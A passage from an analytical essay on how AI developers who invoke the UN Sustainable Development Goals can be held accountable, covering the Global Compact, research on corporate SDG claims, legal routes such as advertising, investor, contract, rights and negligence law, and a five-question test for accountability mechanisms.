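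If the office does not dismiss the allegation as frivolous, it asks the company to send written comments to the person who complained. It can then encourage a settlement, bring in a local branch or another UN body, or refer the case to the Compact's board. A company that refuses to engage within two months may be labeled "non-communicating". A company can be expelled for abuse only as a last resort, and only if it has admitted the abuse or a court or similar body has found it guilty. The office also keeps a broader right to remove a company whose presence harms the Compact's reputation.

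By Bovens's definition, this is the closest the framework comes to accountability. The Compact is a named body that can ask a company for an explanation and impose a consequence, but it mostly doesn't judge cases itself. A community normally needs an admission or a finding by another body before it can expect an expulsion, and by then the expulsion may be less useful to it. The Compact's office also declines cases that a court or agency could handle better. FIDH notes that the board chose the word "matter" over "complaint" to avoid raising false expectations.

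Another rule could leave a complainant worse off. While a case is open, nobody involved should make public statements about it unless the company has admitted the abuse or a court has ruled. The Compact reasons that private talks are more likely to succeed, which may be true if the company wants to put things right. But publicity may be the only pressure a village with no lawyer can apply, and the village would have to give it up in return for a letter.

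### The United States rejects the goals

The framework cannot make governments keep their commitments either. All 193 member states adopted the goals in 2015, but on 4 March 2025 the US representative Edward Heartney told the General Assembly that his country "rejects and denounces" the 2030 Agenda and the goals, and would no longer reaffirm them as a matter of course. *At UN, Trump's domestic policies enter international arena* (Besheer, 2025) reports that he said this during a vote on an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence. The United Nations' *General Assembly Holds 58th Plenary Meeting* records the vote as 162 to 3, with Argentina and Israel joining the United States and two countries abstaining. Global News' *U.S. rejects 2030 UN goals on ending poverty, tackling climate change* called the US statement one of the first renunciations of the goals, if not the first.

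The US position has hardened since. Later in 2025, the US *Explanation of vote* on a set of disarmament resolutions rejected "all references to SDGs" and described the goals as "soft global governance" at odds with US sovereignty. It proposed the phrase "achieving global prosperity" instead. In 2026 the United States and Israel cast the only two votes against a declaration on cities that endorses the 2030 Agenda. The Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw reported that the US objections in that debate were to the declaration's language on climate and gender.

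The United States had little involvement in the goals even before 2025. Lafortune and Sachs, of the UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network, point out that it never presented a national review. Its rejection of the goals has no formal effect on American AI companies, which can still cite them, apply for a logo licence or join the Global Compact. The practical effect may be larger, because citing the goals is unlikely to win a company favour in Washington now, even if it once did, and a company that drops them need not fear criticism from its own government.

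### Can a public promise bind the company that makes it?

A promise can matter even if nobody can enforce it. Once a company announces that it serves Goal 3, on health, critics can quote the announcement, and the company then has to improve, explain itself or look dishonest. On this view, the lack of a UN tribunal matters little, because the public can use the claim itself to put pressure on the company.

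In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) use "aspirational talk" to mean statements of ideals that an organisation has not yet lived up to. They argue that such talk can help to bring about the conduct it describes, since staff may start to act on it and outsiders gain a standard by which to criticise the organisation. They also argue that companies would set themselves easier aims if they could speak only about what they had already achieved. This theoretical account is plausible, but the paper does not measure how often such talk changes conduct.

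*Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) examines the Equator Principles, voluntary rules under which banks assess the social and environmental risks of large projects, such as dams and pipelines, before lending to them. The researchers found that banks that adopt the rules for show can still become committed to them. As bankers and campaigners kept telling stories about what the rules meant, the banks found it harder to treat them as only symbolic. The researchers call this moral entrapment, and the gradual result creeping commitment.

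The goals contain some language that critics can use. Target 16.6 calls for "effective, accountable and transparent institutions at all levels", and target 16.7 calls for participatory decisions. Governments also pledged to leave no one behind and to try to "reach the furthest behind first". A local women's group could ask the chatbot company why its service starts with women who own phones. Access Now did something similar when it named its rival summit "Not AI for Good", using the UN programme's own slogan to criticise it.

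But the banks differed from a typical organization that claims to support the SDGs. The Equator Principles require specific steps for specific loans, so a campaigner can ask to see the assessment for a particular dam. Campaign groups also followed individual banks for years. A statement such as "We support SDG 3" requires no specific steps, and a small AI project in one district may have nobody monitoring it.

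Research on human rights treaties suggests that a promise does little by itself, and more when organised people can press for it to be kept. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) compared government repression across countries from 1976 to 1999. Governments often ratified treaties for show, and ratification did not reliably improve their behaviour, but countries with stronger links to international civil society tended to have better practices. The parallel with companies that invoke the SDGs is loose, because treaties are far more precise than the goals and states are not companies.

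The American case is similar. Barack Obama publicly committed the United States to the goals in 2015, and another president dropped them ten years later. Public commitments bind actors who fear the embarrassment of breaking them, but some actors prefer to break them openly.

### When words and practice separate

Sociologists have a less hopeful account of the same gap. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt policies partly because other people expect them to, then connect those policies only loosely to daily work so that the work runs smoothly. This decoupling does not require anyone to lie. At a chatbot company, for example, sincere communications staff could write an SDG page that the engineers have never read.

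Bromley and Powell (2012) added a second form in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, in which an organisation faithfully carries out a policy that contributes little to its intended result. The chatbot company might appoint an SDG officer, file every report on time and train all its staff in the 17 goals, while the chatbot keeps missing danger signs. This form is harder to spot because an auditor who checks whether the company followed its policy will find that it did.

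Aspirational talk and decoupling both describe a company that claims more than it does. If aspirational talk works, the gap between words and conduct should shrink over the years, whereas under decoupling it should stay the same or widen while the language improves. A single report is not enough to tell which is happening, so the useful evidence covers many organisations or a long period.

### What happened after organisations invoked the goals

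The broadest evidence concerns the goals' political effects. *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (Biermann, Hickmann, Sénit et al., 2022) reviewed over 3,000 scientific studies published between 2016 and April 2021. It concluded that the goals had some effect on institutions and policies, from local government to the UN, but that this effect was largely "discursive", meaning that the goals changed how people understood and talked about sustainable development. It found that they rarely led to changes in laws or in how money was allocated.

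A review of this kind depends on what other researchers chose to study, so effects that seem rare may not have been studied yet. Five years was also a short time for the goals to affect budgets. By 2026 there were more signs that they had. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Brazil, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau use the goals to guide national budgeting, and that Italy and Saudi Arabia use them to coordinate ministries. These are the governments' own accounts, and a budget organised around the goals may fund the same things as before. But they are claims about money, so a parliament or an auditor could check them.

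Evidence on companies is less encouraging. Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, compared members of the Global Compact with non-members among nearly 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. "Bluewashing" means using an association with the UN, whose flag is blue, to improve a company's image. Members did worse than non-members on the costly and fundamental measures and better only on the more superficial ones.

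This matches what the Compact's rules reward. A member must publish something every year, which takes less effort than changing how a factory runs. The comparison does not prove that joining made companies worse, since those with bad records may have had more reason to join. But it does weigh against the idea that membership alone gradually brings conduct into line with what members promise, because ten years should have been long enough for some growth in commitment to show.

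A later study of the SDGs themselves, *Organizations' engagement with sustainable development goals* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Urbieta and Boiral, 2022), examined the sustainability reports of 1,370 organisations. It found that most engagement with the goals was superficial, and suggested that this amounted to SDG-washing, the use of the goals for reputation without matching conduct. The sample is large enough that the pattern is hard to dismiss as a few bad examples.

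The evidence for washing is weaker than the evidence for superficial reports. A report shows what an organisation writes about itself, and a company could describe excellent work with a page of icons or dull work in convincing detail. To establish washing, a researcher also needs to know what the organisation did, from a source it does not control. The Global Compact study included measures of performance, but only for years before the SDGs existed, and the study of reports relied on what organisations wrote about their own work on the SDGs.

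### What the research can tell us about AI developers

None of these studies set out to examine AI developers. Sustainability reports come mainly from established organisations with staff to write them, whereas many of the people who invoke the goals for an AI system are researchers, charities or start-ups that publish no such report. They may be more sincere than a large company with a reputation to protect, but they may also be less able to keep a promise, because a grant can run out before anyone knows whether the system worked.

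Comparisons between companies are also, at best, indirect evidence about any single AI system. They can show whether a company as a whole pollutes less or treats its workers better, but a large technology company could improve on all of those measures and still run a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, or do badly on them and run a good one.

The evidence doesn't justify giving an organisation credit in advance for invoking the goals, because it doesn't show that most organisations that did so went on to change their conduct. It doesn't justify presuming bad faith either. A developer who says "we support SDG 3" has told the reader almost nothing about how it will behave, and better information has to come from the project itself.

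Researchers could test this more directly by comparing AI projects that made SDG claims with similar ones that made none. They could count how many in each group opened a complaints channel, corrected a reported fault or published a disappointing result over the next few years. If the projects that made claims did these things more often, and most often where local groups were watching, that would support the idea of creeping commitment. If the two groups differed only in the number of reports they published, decoupling would be the better explanation.

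The leverage of the woman with the headache depends on how specific the company's public claims were. If the company published a claim with a named district, a figure and a date, a local newspaper could compare her case with that claim and ask for an explanation. The company might answer to protect its reputation, but it could also ignore the article, and no UN body would make it reply.

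## When a public claim can be enforced in law

The chatbot company's support for Goal 3 almost certainly doesn't, on its own, give the woman who received the wrong advice a legal case, because the goals create no duty that a court could apply to a company. An SDG claim can trigger legal duties if the company puts it in an advertisement, a statement to investors, a compulsory report or a contract. But most of the laws that create these duties protect customers, investors or funders, and the people the system was meant to help may be none of these.

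| Route | What the claimant must usually show | Who can act | What the affected community gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising law | The claim is likely to mislead consumers and influence their choices | Regulators, and in some countries consumers or associations | A corrected advertisement, and sometimes money for misled customers |
| Investor law | An important statement was false; private investors must also show intent or recklessness, and a loss | Securities regulators, prosecutors, investors | Usually nothing |
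| Reporting law | The company left out or misstated required information | National supervisors | Information |
| Contract | The company broke a term | The parties, and outsiders only in limited cases | Whatever the funder or buyer insists on |
| Rights against the state | The government breached a right | The person affected, and sometimes an association | Compensation or a change in the service |
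| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, was careless and caused harm | The injured person | Compensation |

### Whether the goals are themselves law

The 2030 Agenda is soft law, meaning an international text that guides conduct but creates no legal duty. Österdahl, in *Agenda 2030 as a source of law*, notes that governments chose to set "goals", which they can reach or miss, instead of "undertakings". She finds that the detailed targets do little to make the commitment more binding. Guiry (2024), in *Why Do States Adhere to the Sustainable Development Goals?*, adds that the framework has no sanctions and no procedure for settling disputes.

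Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Guiry reports one view that the goals are too indeterminate to be law, and another that governments can treat them as binding because they negotiated every target and almost all of them approved the result. In Development and Cooperation's *Acceptance, not enforcement*, the law professor Markus Kaltenborn and the German official Heike Kuhn argue that soft law has strengths because governments will promise more in a text that no court enforces, and peer pressure can then hold them to those promises.

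Soft law can also become binding. ESCWA's *International Human Rights Law and the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development*, a bulletin from the UN's commission for Western Asia, explains that the goals could become customary law if enough states pursued them and believed that the law required them to. That belief is hard to find, since some governments insist that the goals are voluntary and the United States rejects them. Even then, the goals would primarily bind states, so holding the chatbot company accountable would still require some other law.

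### Vague aspirations and checkable facts

Most of those other laws apply only if someone has said something false. "We support SDG 3" is hard to prove false, for the same reasons it is hard to check. American courts often dismiss statements like this as "puffery", talk so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. A court can test a claim like "We cut maternal deaths by 20%" by asking how many women died and how many would have died otherwise.

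The company may also have to prove its claim. The Danish Consumer Ombudsman's *Environmental Marketing by Traders* (2024) explains that advertisers in Denmark must be able to document their factual claims, and that showing that a claim is probably true is not enough. The chatbot company would need decades of data to detect a 20% fall in deaths, so under such a rule it could lose a case for advertising that figure even if the figure were true.

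A precise claim about an AI system can give the authorities much more to investigate than a vague promise such as "safer care for all". Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI tool that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a settlement in September 2024, the company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it measured accuracy.

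The law can therefore reward companies for saying less. The UN Global Compact's *Handreichung Nachhaltigkeitskommunikation*, a German guide to sustainability communication, calls deliberate silence about real achievements "greenhushing". It cites a 2024 survey by the consultancy South Pole in which more than half of companies said they had cut back their public communication on sustainability. A specific claim is somewhat more credible than a vague one because the company took a risk by publishing it.

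A vague claim can still carry legal risk. Norway's Consumer Authority (2020) treats "We invest in a fairer world" as vague and prefers a measurable claim, such as a pledge to halve emissions. It normally considers broad words like "sustainable" or "ethical" misleading if the advertiser does not explain them, and requires stronger evidence for sweeping claims than for narrow ones. The British government's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when making environmental claims*, also warns that broad terms are more likely to mislead.

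In *Supergroup Internet Ltd* (2025), the ASA, Britain's advertising watchdog, examined an online advertisement in which the clothing brand Superdry promised "Sustainable Style". The watchdog ruled against three fashion brands that day over their use of the word "sustainable", according to *ASA Rulings on Environmental Claims* (2025), a note from the cosmetics trade body CTPA.

### Advertising to European consumers

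The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), which took effect for traders in September 2026, added "environmental or social characteristics" to the product features that traders must not misrepresent to consumers. Its preamble mentions human rights, gender equality and contributions to social initiatives, so the directive could cover a false claim about Goal 5. For a health claim, an authority could also rely on other listed features, including a product's benefits, its risks and the results to expect from using it.

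The directive is much stricter about environmental claims. A trader may not call a product "green" or "climate friendly" without explaining the claim alongside it or showing recognised excellent environmental performance, for example through an official ecolabel. Promises about future environmental performance need a public plan, measurable targets and regular checks by an independent expert. These rules do not cover social claims. Advertising that "our AI supports SDG 13" (climate) may therefore break the law outright. To act against "our AI supports SDG 3" (health), an authority would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead people and affect their choices.

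The coloured SDG icons might also count as sustainability labels, which the directive bans unless a public authority established them or a certification scheme with independent monitoring supports them. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) gives the preliminary view that even a green leaf beside a logo might be a label if consumers would see it as a mark of quality. The Commission also expects labels from authorities outside the EU to need a certification scheme. The UN does not certify products that carry its icons, so a company that used one as a mark of quality would risk breaking the ban, though a court would have to decide whether consumers saw the icon that way.

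Some of the national authorities that enforce these rules fit Bovens's definition of a forum well. Norway's authority can demand documents, decide whether an advertisement is unlawful, ban it and impose a financial penalty. In Denmark anyone can complain to the ombudsman, so a campaign group could start a case without having bought anything. The ombudsman objected when an electricity retailer advertised its aim of removing a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The retailer's growth plans listed the markets it hoped to enter but didn't explain how it would remove the gas.

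In Germany, consumer associations can go to court themselves. In June 2025, after an association sued, Cologne's regional court ordered the supermarket chain REWE to stop an advertising practice (Landgericht Köln, 2025). In November, the same court decided a separate case about a video that described an infrastructure fund as "always" in line with the UN goals and showed the UN's logo for them (Landgericht Köln, 2025). According to the fund's own documents, it gave priority to four goals and "can also" contribute to five others. Because the video said "always", the claimant could compare its claim with those documents.

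The EU rules cover only sales to consumers, which is their main limitation for the people an AI system affects. If the chatbot company sells its service to a health ministry, which offers it to women for free, the rules do not cover the company's sales pitch to the ministry. Danish law also protects business customers, but it does not apply to political statements. A minister or UN official who credits AI with advancing the goals is therefore unlikely to face such a case.

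EU law entitles consumers harmed by a misleading practice to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction. But these would probably do little for a woman outside the EU whose complaint is about medical advice rather than a purchase. An authority might make the company rewrite its advertisement, but the chatbot could still miss danger signs.

### Deceptive practices in the United States

American federal law bans "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a statement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It also expects advertisers to have evidence before they make an objective claim. Only the FTC can sue under this law, and it has no authority over most genuine non-profits, including many of the groups that build AI for social good.

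The FTC has used these powers against exaggerated AI claims. It alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company settled, and the final order in 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The company's lack of evidence for its comparison was enough, and the FTC did not have to prove that AI can't help people with legal problems.

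State laws often allow private lawsuits too, including some over statements about people far away. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike over its public defence of working conditions in its Asian suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech, so Nike could be liable if they were false. The case settled the next year, and Nike agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a group that monitors factories. The workers were not parties to the case and received no damages. In 2004 California's voters limited such lawsuits to people who had themselves lost money or property.

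Washington, D.C. still lets non-profits sue on behalf of consumers. When the Earth Island Institute challenged Coca-Cola's statements about sustainability, a trial judge dismissed the case partly because the statements were aspirational. The city's appeals court revived the case in 2024, holding that such statements can mislead when consumers read them together. On that reasoning, a company that surrounded its chatbot with SDG icons and pictures of healthy mothers might have to defend the overall impression they create, even if no single sentence was false.

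### Statements to investors

Under the main American anti-fraud rule, private investors can sue a company over a false or misleading statement of material (important) fact. They must show that the company made the statement knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money by relying on it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, does not have to prove reliance or loss.

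Several cases have involved "AI washing", the exaggeration of what a company does with AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 after the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that they had not used AI in the ways they claimed. In April 2025 US authorities charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. Saniger had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, but the authorities alleged that workers overseas entered the orders by hand.

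These cases depended on what a product did, which a regulator can investigate. An investor would struggle to show that "we support SDG 3" was material, let alone false. If a company claimed that 5,000 women used its chatbot when only 500 did, investors might have a strong case, but the women would have none unless they owned shares.

Securities law can punish a false claim about a community's safety without compensating the community. In January 2019, a dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Vale, accusing it of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, partly through its sustainability reports. Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023. Compensation for the region came from separate proceedings in Brazil.

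### Compulsory reports after the EU's cuts

EU law requires some companies to report on sustainability whether or not they advertise their sustainability work, and one of its reporting standards concerns affected communities. A company with significant effects on communities has to describe how it engages with them and how they can raise concerns. These reports could show whether a complaints channel exists, which a company's SDG page usually leaves out.

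Far fewer companies will have to report than the EU first planned. In 2024, the law covered all large companies and almost all listed ones, as the Danish Consumer Ombudsman noted. The EU postponed many companies' duties in 2025, and in February 2026 it limited the law to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover. A start-up with a pregnancy chatbot would fall far below these thresholds.

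The 2026 changes also weakened a related law that requires large companies to look for and address harm to people and the environment in their operations and supply chains. Starting in 2029, it will apply only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. The EU also dropped a common rule that would have let victims claim compensation when a company failed in these duties, so victims must rely on national law.

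Where the reporting law still applies, auditors examine the reports and national supervisors can act on failures. The reports give a community information that may help it bring a case under another law. But the reporting law doesn't give the community a right to make the company change a system, and a company could accurately report that it has no complaints channel.

### Contracts with funders and governments

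A contract can make a goal legally binding. Suppose a foundation's grant agreement requires skilled staff to attend 85% of users' births by the end of 2028. If the company falls short, the foundation may be able to withhold the next payment or recover money, depending on the terms. A health ministry that buys the chatbot could also require safety tests, a human reviewer and the right to switch the system off. To enforce these terms, the foundation or ministry would have to prove only that the company broke them, not that it lied.

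Communities have difficulty enforcing a contract they did not sign, because courts usually let only the parties enforce it. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, factory workers from several countries sued Wal-Mart, relying on the labour standards in its contracts with suppliers. A US appeal court rejected their claim in 2009. It found that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect factories but had not promised the workers that it would. In 2011 the US Supreme Court also refused to let clinics for poor patients sue drug companies over price limits in the companies' agreements with the government, although the limits protected the clinics as customers.

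Communities face similar obstacles when they try to enforce the terms of development loans. Fishermen and farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector lender, over a coal power plant it had financed. They argued, among other things, that the loan agreement contained environmental protections meant to benefit them. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the lender did not have absolute immunity, but lower courts later dismissed the case because it was mainly about conduct in India.

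The parties can avoid this problem. In England, a 1999 law lets outsiders enforce a contract that expressly gives them that right and identifies them by name or as a group. A contract for the chatbot could give the right to "women registered with the service". Accepting such a clause would do far more to make a developer accountable than displaying all 17 goal icons on its website. When a developer cites a contract as evidence of accountability, it is useful to ask who can enforce it.

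### The rights behind the goals

There is a serious argument that the goals have more legal force than this suggests, because an SDG claim about a public service points to duties that existed long before the goals. The Danish Institute for Human Rights, cited by Kaltenborn and Kuhn, found that 156 of the 169 targets reflect human rights and basic labour standards. Goal 3 overlaps with the right to health in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which binds the states that have ratified it. ESCWA likewise links Goals 1 and 2 to the covenant's rights to food and an adequate standard of living.

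A case from Brazil shows how strong the argument can be. In 2002 Alyne da Silva Pimentel, six months pregnant, went to a private health centre with nausea and abdominal pain. The staff sent her home, and she died a few days later after delays in her treatment. Her mother took the case to the UN committee on discrimination against women. In 2011 the committee found that Brazil had violated da Silva Pimentel's rights and was responsible for private clinics to which it outsourced care. Brazil later compensated her mother.

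A health ministry that used the chatbot as part of its maternity service would be in much the same position, and could not easily escape responsibility by blaming the company. The woman would still need a treaty her country had accepted or a right its courts enforce. Some national courts do enforce such rights. Uganda's Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the government's failure to provide adequate maternal health services violated the constitution, and ordered it to increase funding.

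Courts have applied rights to government software as well. In 2020 a Dutch court halted the use of SyRI, a system that combined personal data to identify people at risk of committing welfare fraud. Civil society groups brought the case, and the court found that the law behind the system violated the right to private life. None of these cases depended on an SDG claim, but such a claim could help people find the relevant right. If a ministry presents an AI system as a way to deliver Goal 3, a lawyer will know to look at the right to health.

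The argument is weaker against a private developer, because human rights treaties mainly bind states. The main exception is a company that takes over a public function. In 2014 South Africa's Constitutional Court held that Cash Paymaster Services, a private company that distributed social grants, had constitutional duties because millions of people depended on it. In 2017, after the human rights organisation Black Sash brought a case, the court ordered the company to keep paying the grants after its contract ended. A developer that ran a country's benefits system might face similar duties under a similar constitution, but one that offered an optional chatbot to pregnant women probably would not, even if it supported Goal 3.

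### Public commitments as evidence of a duty of care

The woman could also sue the company for negligence. She would have to show that it owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her harm. Courts have sometimes considered a company's public commitments when deciding whether such a duty might exist.

The best-known example is *Vedanta v Lungowe*, in which Zambian villagers sued a British mining company over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. Vedanta argued that the subsidiary alone was responsible. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, partly because Vedanta had published material presenting itself as responsible for environmental standards across the group. The court added that a parent company might owe a duty if it claimed to supervise its subsidiaries, even if it did not actually supervise them. In 2013 a Canadian court had similarly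 allowed Indigenous people from Guatemala to continue their lawsuit against Hudbay Minerals over violence near a mine, after considering, among other things, the company's public statements about security and human rights.

Both companies settled before trial, so neither case established that a public commitment had created a duty. The statements mattered as evidence of who controlled the dangerous activity, which "We support SDG 3" does not show. A statement such as "our nurses review every message that mentions a danger sign" would be far more useful to the woman, because it describes a safeguard she might have relied on.

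She may have a legal claim even without a public commitment. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounted fares for bereaved relatives. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded the passenger about C$800, including fees. A medical case would be much harder. The woman's main evidence would be the message that told her to rest, but she would need experts to show that a careful company would have caught the error and that earlier treatment would have prevented her illness. She would also need a court with authority over the company and enough money to pay a lawyer.

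## Telling a benefit claim from an accountability mechanism

Few of the people an AI system affects can afford to sue, so developers often point to something less formal than a lawsuit when critics ask who holds them to account. The company behind the pregnancy chatbot might show the woman with the headache its annual impact report, its ethics principles or a page where she can leave feedback. Some of these could help her, but most only describe the good the company does or hopes to do.

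A reader can test anything a developer offers as proof of accountability by asking who must answer, to whom, and about what, what right those people have to ask questions, and what consequences can follow. These five questions apply Bovens's definition of accountability to a single project. If the developer can't answer one of them, it has offered a statement about benefits or useful information, but not accountability.

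### Seven things a developer might offer

The table applies the test to seven arrangements in their usual form.

| Offered as proof | Who must answer | To whom | About what | Right to question | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact report | Nobody | Readers in general | Whatever the company includes | None | Possible bad publicity |
| Ethics principles | Nobody | Nobody named | The company's values | None | None |
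| Advisory board | Managers who attend | Members the company chose | Items on the agenda | Members can ask, but managers can decline to answer | A member may resign |
| Outside audit | Staff who agreed to take part | The auditors | Topics agreed in advance | Lasts as long as the company cooperates | A poor rating, perhaps in public |
| Feedback form | Nobody | The sender | Whatever the sender raises | The sender can write, but nobody has to reply | None |
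| Funder's review | The company | The foundation | The terms of the grant | The foundation can demand records | Loss of money |
| Community agreement with power to suspend | The company | A named local assembly | Harm and broken promises | The assembly can summon managers and see records | Suspension until the company fixes the fault |

Only the funder's review and the community agreement clearly pass, and only the agreement gives the woman a forum of her own. But an arrangement's terms matter more than its name. An advisory board would pass if the company needed its approval to keep the chatbot running, and a community agreement that the company could cancel at a week's notice would fail.

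An evaluator can therefore ask the developer for the document that sets out the forum's powers, and for an example of the forum making the developer do something it didn't want to do. A developer with no such example may still be accountable, because the prospect of a sanction can deter abuse before it happens (Grant and Keohane 2005, *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*). But if the forum has met for five years and never changed anything, the developer should be able to explain why.

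The severity of the sanction matters too. In *Democratic Accountability in a 'Demos' Less Global Space*, Dania (2021) warns that people may accept a very mild sanction and keep breaking the rules, while a very severe one discourages them from taking any risks. If an assembly could only switch off the whole chatbot, it might never do so, because 5,000 women a year would lose a service that most of them may find useful. It would be easier to suspend only the advice on danger signs and have a nurse answer those messages until the company fixed the fault.

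### Answering to funders and answering to communities

People who study charities call accountability to funders and authorities "upward" and accountability to the people a charity serves "downward". A developer can have strong upward accountability and no downward accountability. The foundation that funded the chatbot can ask how the company spent its grant and whether skilled staff attended 85% of users' births. If both answers are satisfactory, the foundation has no particular reason to ask about one woman's headache.

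The two kinds of accountability differ in who is entitled to judge. Grant and Keohane call them the delegation model, in which the people who entrust someone with power hold that person to account, and the participation model, in which the people affected do so. They use the distinction to explain a long dispute over the World Bank. Its officials see themselves as highly accountable because they answer to their superiors and to the governments that fund the Bank. Its critics call it unaccountable because it does not answer to the poor people its projects affect. Each side is right under its own model, and an AI developer who says "we are fully accountable" may also be right under only one of them.

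Grant and Keohane also list seven mechanisms that constrain powerful organisations in world politics. Managers can discipline their staff, a supervising body can restrain an organisation it controls, funders can withhold money, and courts can enforce rules. Investors and consumers can take their money elsewhere, similar organisations can refuse to cooperate, and the public can think less of the organisation. The women who use the chatbot don't pay for it, so they have little power as consumers. They could damage the company's reputation only if a journalist or campaigner took an interest. Of the seven mechanisms, only legal action could compel the company to answer one of these women directly, and she would have to bring the case.

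Being a charity doesn't solve this problem. Grant and Keohane observed that few non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had clear procedures for answering to anyone except their donors and members. They also cite a 2003 study in which the One World Trust rated seven NGOs, six companies and five intergovernmental bodies on matters such as complaints procedures and access to information. The three types scored about the same on average. The sample is small and old, but the result is a reason not to treat non-profit status as evidence of accountability.

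A well-known difficulty with the participation model is deciding who counts as affected. Grant and Keohane note that if everyone affected by a decision had a right to take part in it, anyone who buys gasoline could join the meetings of OPEC, the oil producers' group. A developer who promises to benefit humanity faces the same problem. The problem is much smaller for the chatbot company because it claims to serve a specific district, where it can find the pregnant women, their families and the nurses.

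Aid organisations have tried for decades to answer to the people they serve, with mixed results. Rubenstein (2024), in *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations*, quotes a report based on thousands of interviews with aid recipients and their neighbours in dozens of countries, which found that much of what aid groups do "escapes local scrutiny and control". Some organisations responded with complaints procedures, local ombudsmen, surveys and listening sessions. Rubenstein thinks these efforts helped on the whole, but notes that some complaints procedures went unused because they required literacy.

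Rubenstein also warns that an outside organisation can entrench itself by governing more inclusively. If people take their problems to the organisation, they may stop pressing their own government, which will remain after the organisation leaves. For the chatbot company, this is a reason to give an existing hospital committee power over the system before setting up a new council of its own.

Funders can also take complaints directly from the people they aim to serve. After decades of criticism, the World Bank set up the Inspection Panel and the Compliance Advisor/Ombudsman, which hear complaints from communities affected by its projects, or from others on their behalf. Graham and Zvobgo (2018), in *The World Bank as an Enforcer of Human Rights*, describe them as the first venues where private parties could hold international organisations accountable for harm from their operations. A foundation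 that funds AI projects could do the same on a small scale by letting people in the district complain to it directly.

Such a channel serves a different purpose from evaluation, and an organisation can be good at one without the other. *Making Global Governance Accountable* (2023) treats evaluation, access to information and grievance handling as separate mechanisms, and rates the International Monetary Fund as strong on evaluation but weak on access to information. A developer that offers a thorough evaluation as proof of accountability may not be addressing what the community wants to know.

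### When somebody stronger acts for the community

Downward accountability assumes that the community has some power. A factory worker who is poor and easy to replace can't do much to punish a multinational company, however clear the worker's rights are. For such cases, Rubenstein (2007), in *Accountability in an Unequal World*, proposes a second-best arrangement called surrogate accountability, in which a stronger third party holds the powerful actor to account on behalf of people who cannot do it themselves.

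Dania explains that the surrogate can step in at any of three stages: setting the standards, finding out whether the actor met them, and imposing a sanction. In the chatbot's district, a midwives' association could set a standard for advice on danger signs, a journalist could collect wrong answers, and the health ministry could suspend its contract with the company. Even if the woman contributed only her own story, the company would have to deal with people it couldn't easily ignore.

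Rubenstein considers surrogate accountability usually inferior to the ordinary kind, partly because the surrogate rarely answers to the people it acts for. Dania quotes her example of donors who punish an NGO for delivering poor aid, while the people who receive the aid can't punish the donors. Many surrogates also appoint themselves. Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald (2013) studied private schemes to protect workers' rights. In most of these schemes, consumers and activists hold the managers to account on the workers' behalf. In some cases the workers did not seem to welcome what the schemes did for them.

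A surrogate can also get its facts wrong. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dispose of an oil installation in the North Sea, saying the installation contained 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly hurt Shell's reputation, but Greenpeace later had to admit it had greatly overestimated the amount. An independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's much lower figure, as Grant and Keohane recount.

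Rubenstein would judge a surrogate by how closely its actions match what the affected people would have done in its place. By that standard, a surrogate is adequate if the people can't act for themselves without undue burden or risk, and if it has found out what they want, has enough power to impose a consequence, and has no strong reason to hold back. A minister who launched the chatbot on television can suspend it but may not want to admit a mistake, while the midwives have no such reason to hold back but lack the power to suspend it. Together with an independent regulator, the midwives might make a good surrogate.

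How well a surrogate can represent someone also depends on the issue. Every pregnant woman wants the chatbot to recognise danger signs, so a competent regulator can represent her on that with little risk of getting her wishes wrong. She may disagree with the regulator, or with other women, about whether the company should share her messages with researchers or tell her husband that she is ill. Nobody can represent her adequately on questions like these without asking her. Dania adds that surrogates should try to make themselves unnecessary by helping people gain the power to act on their own.

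### An audit for projects that promise to do good

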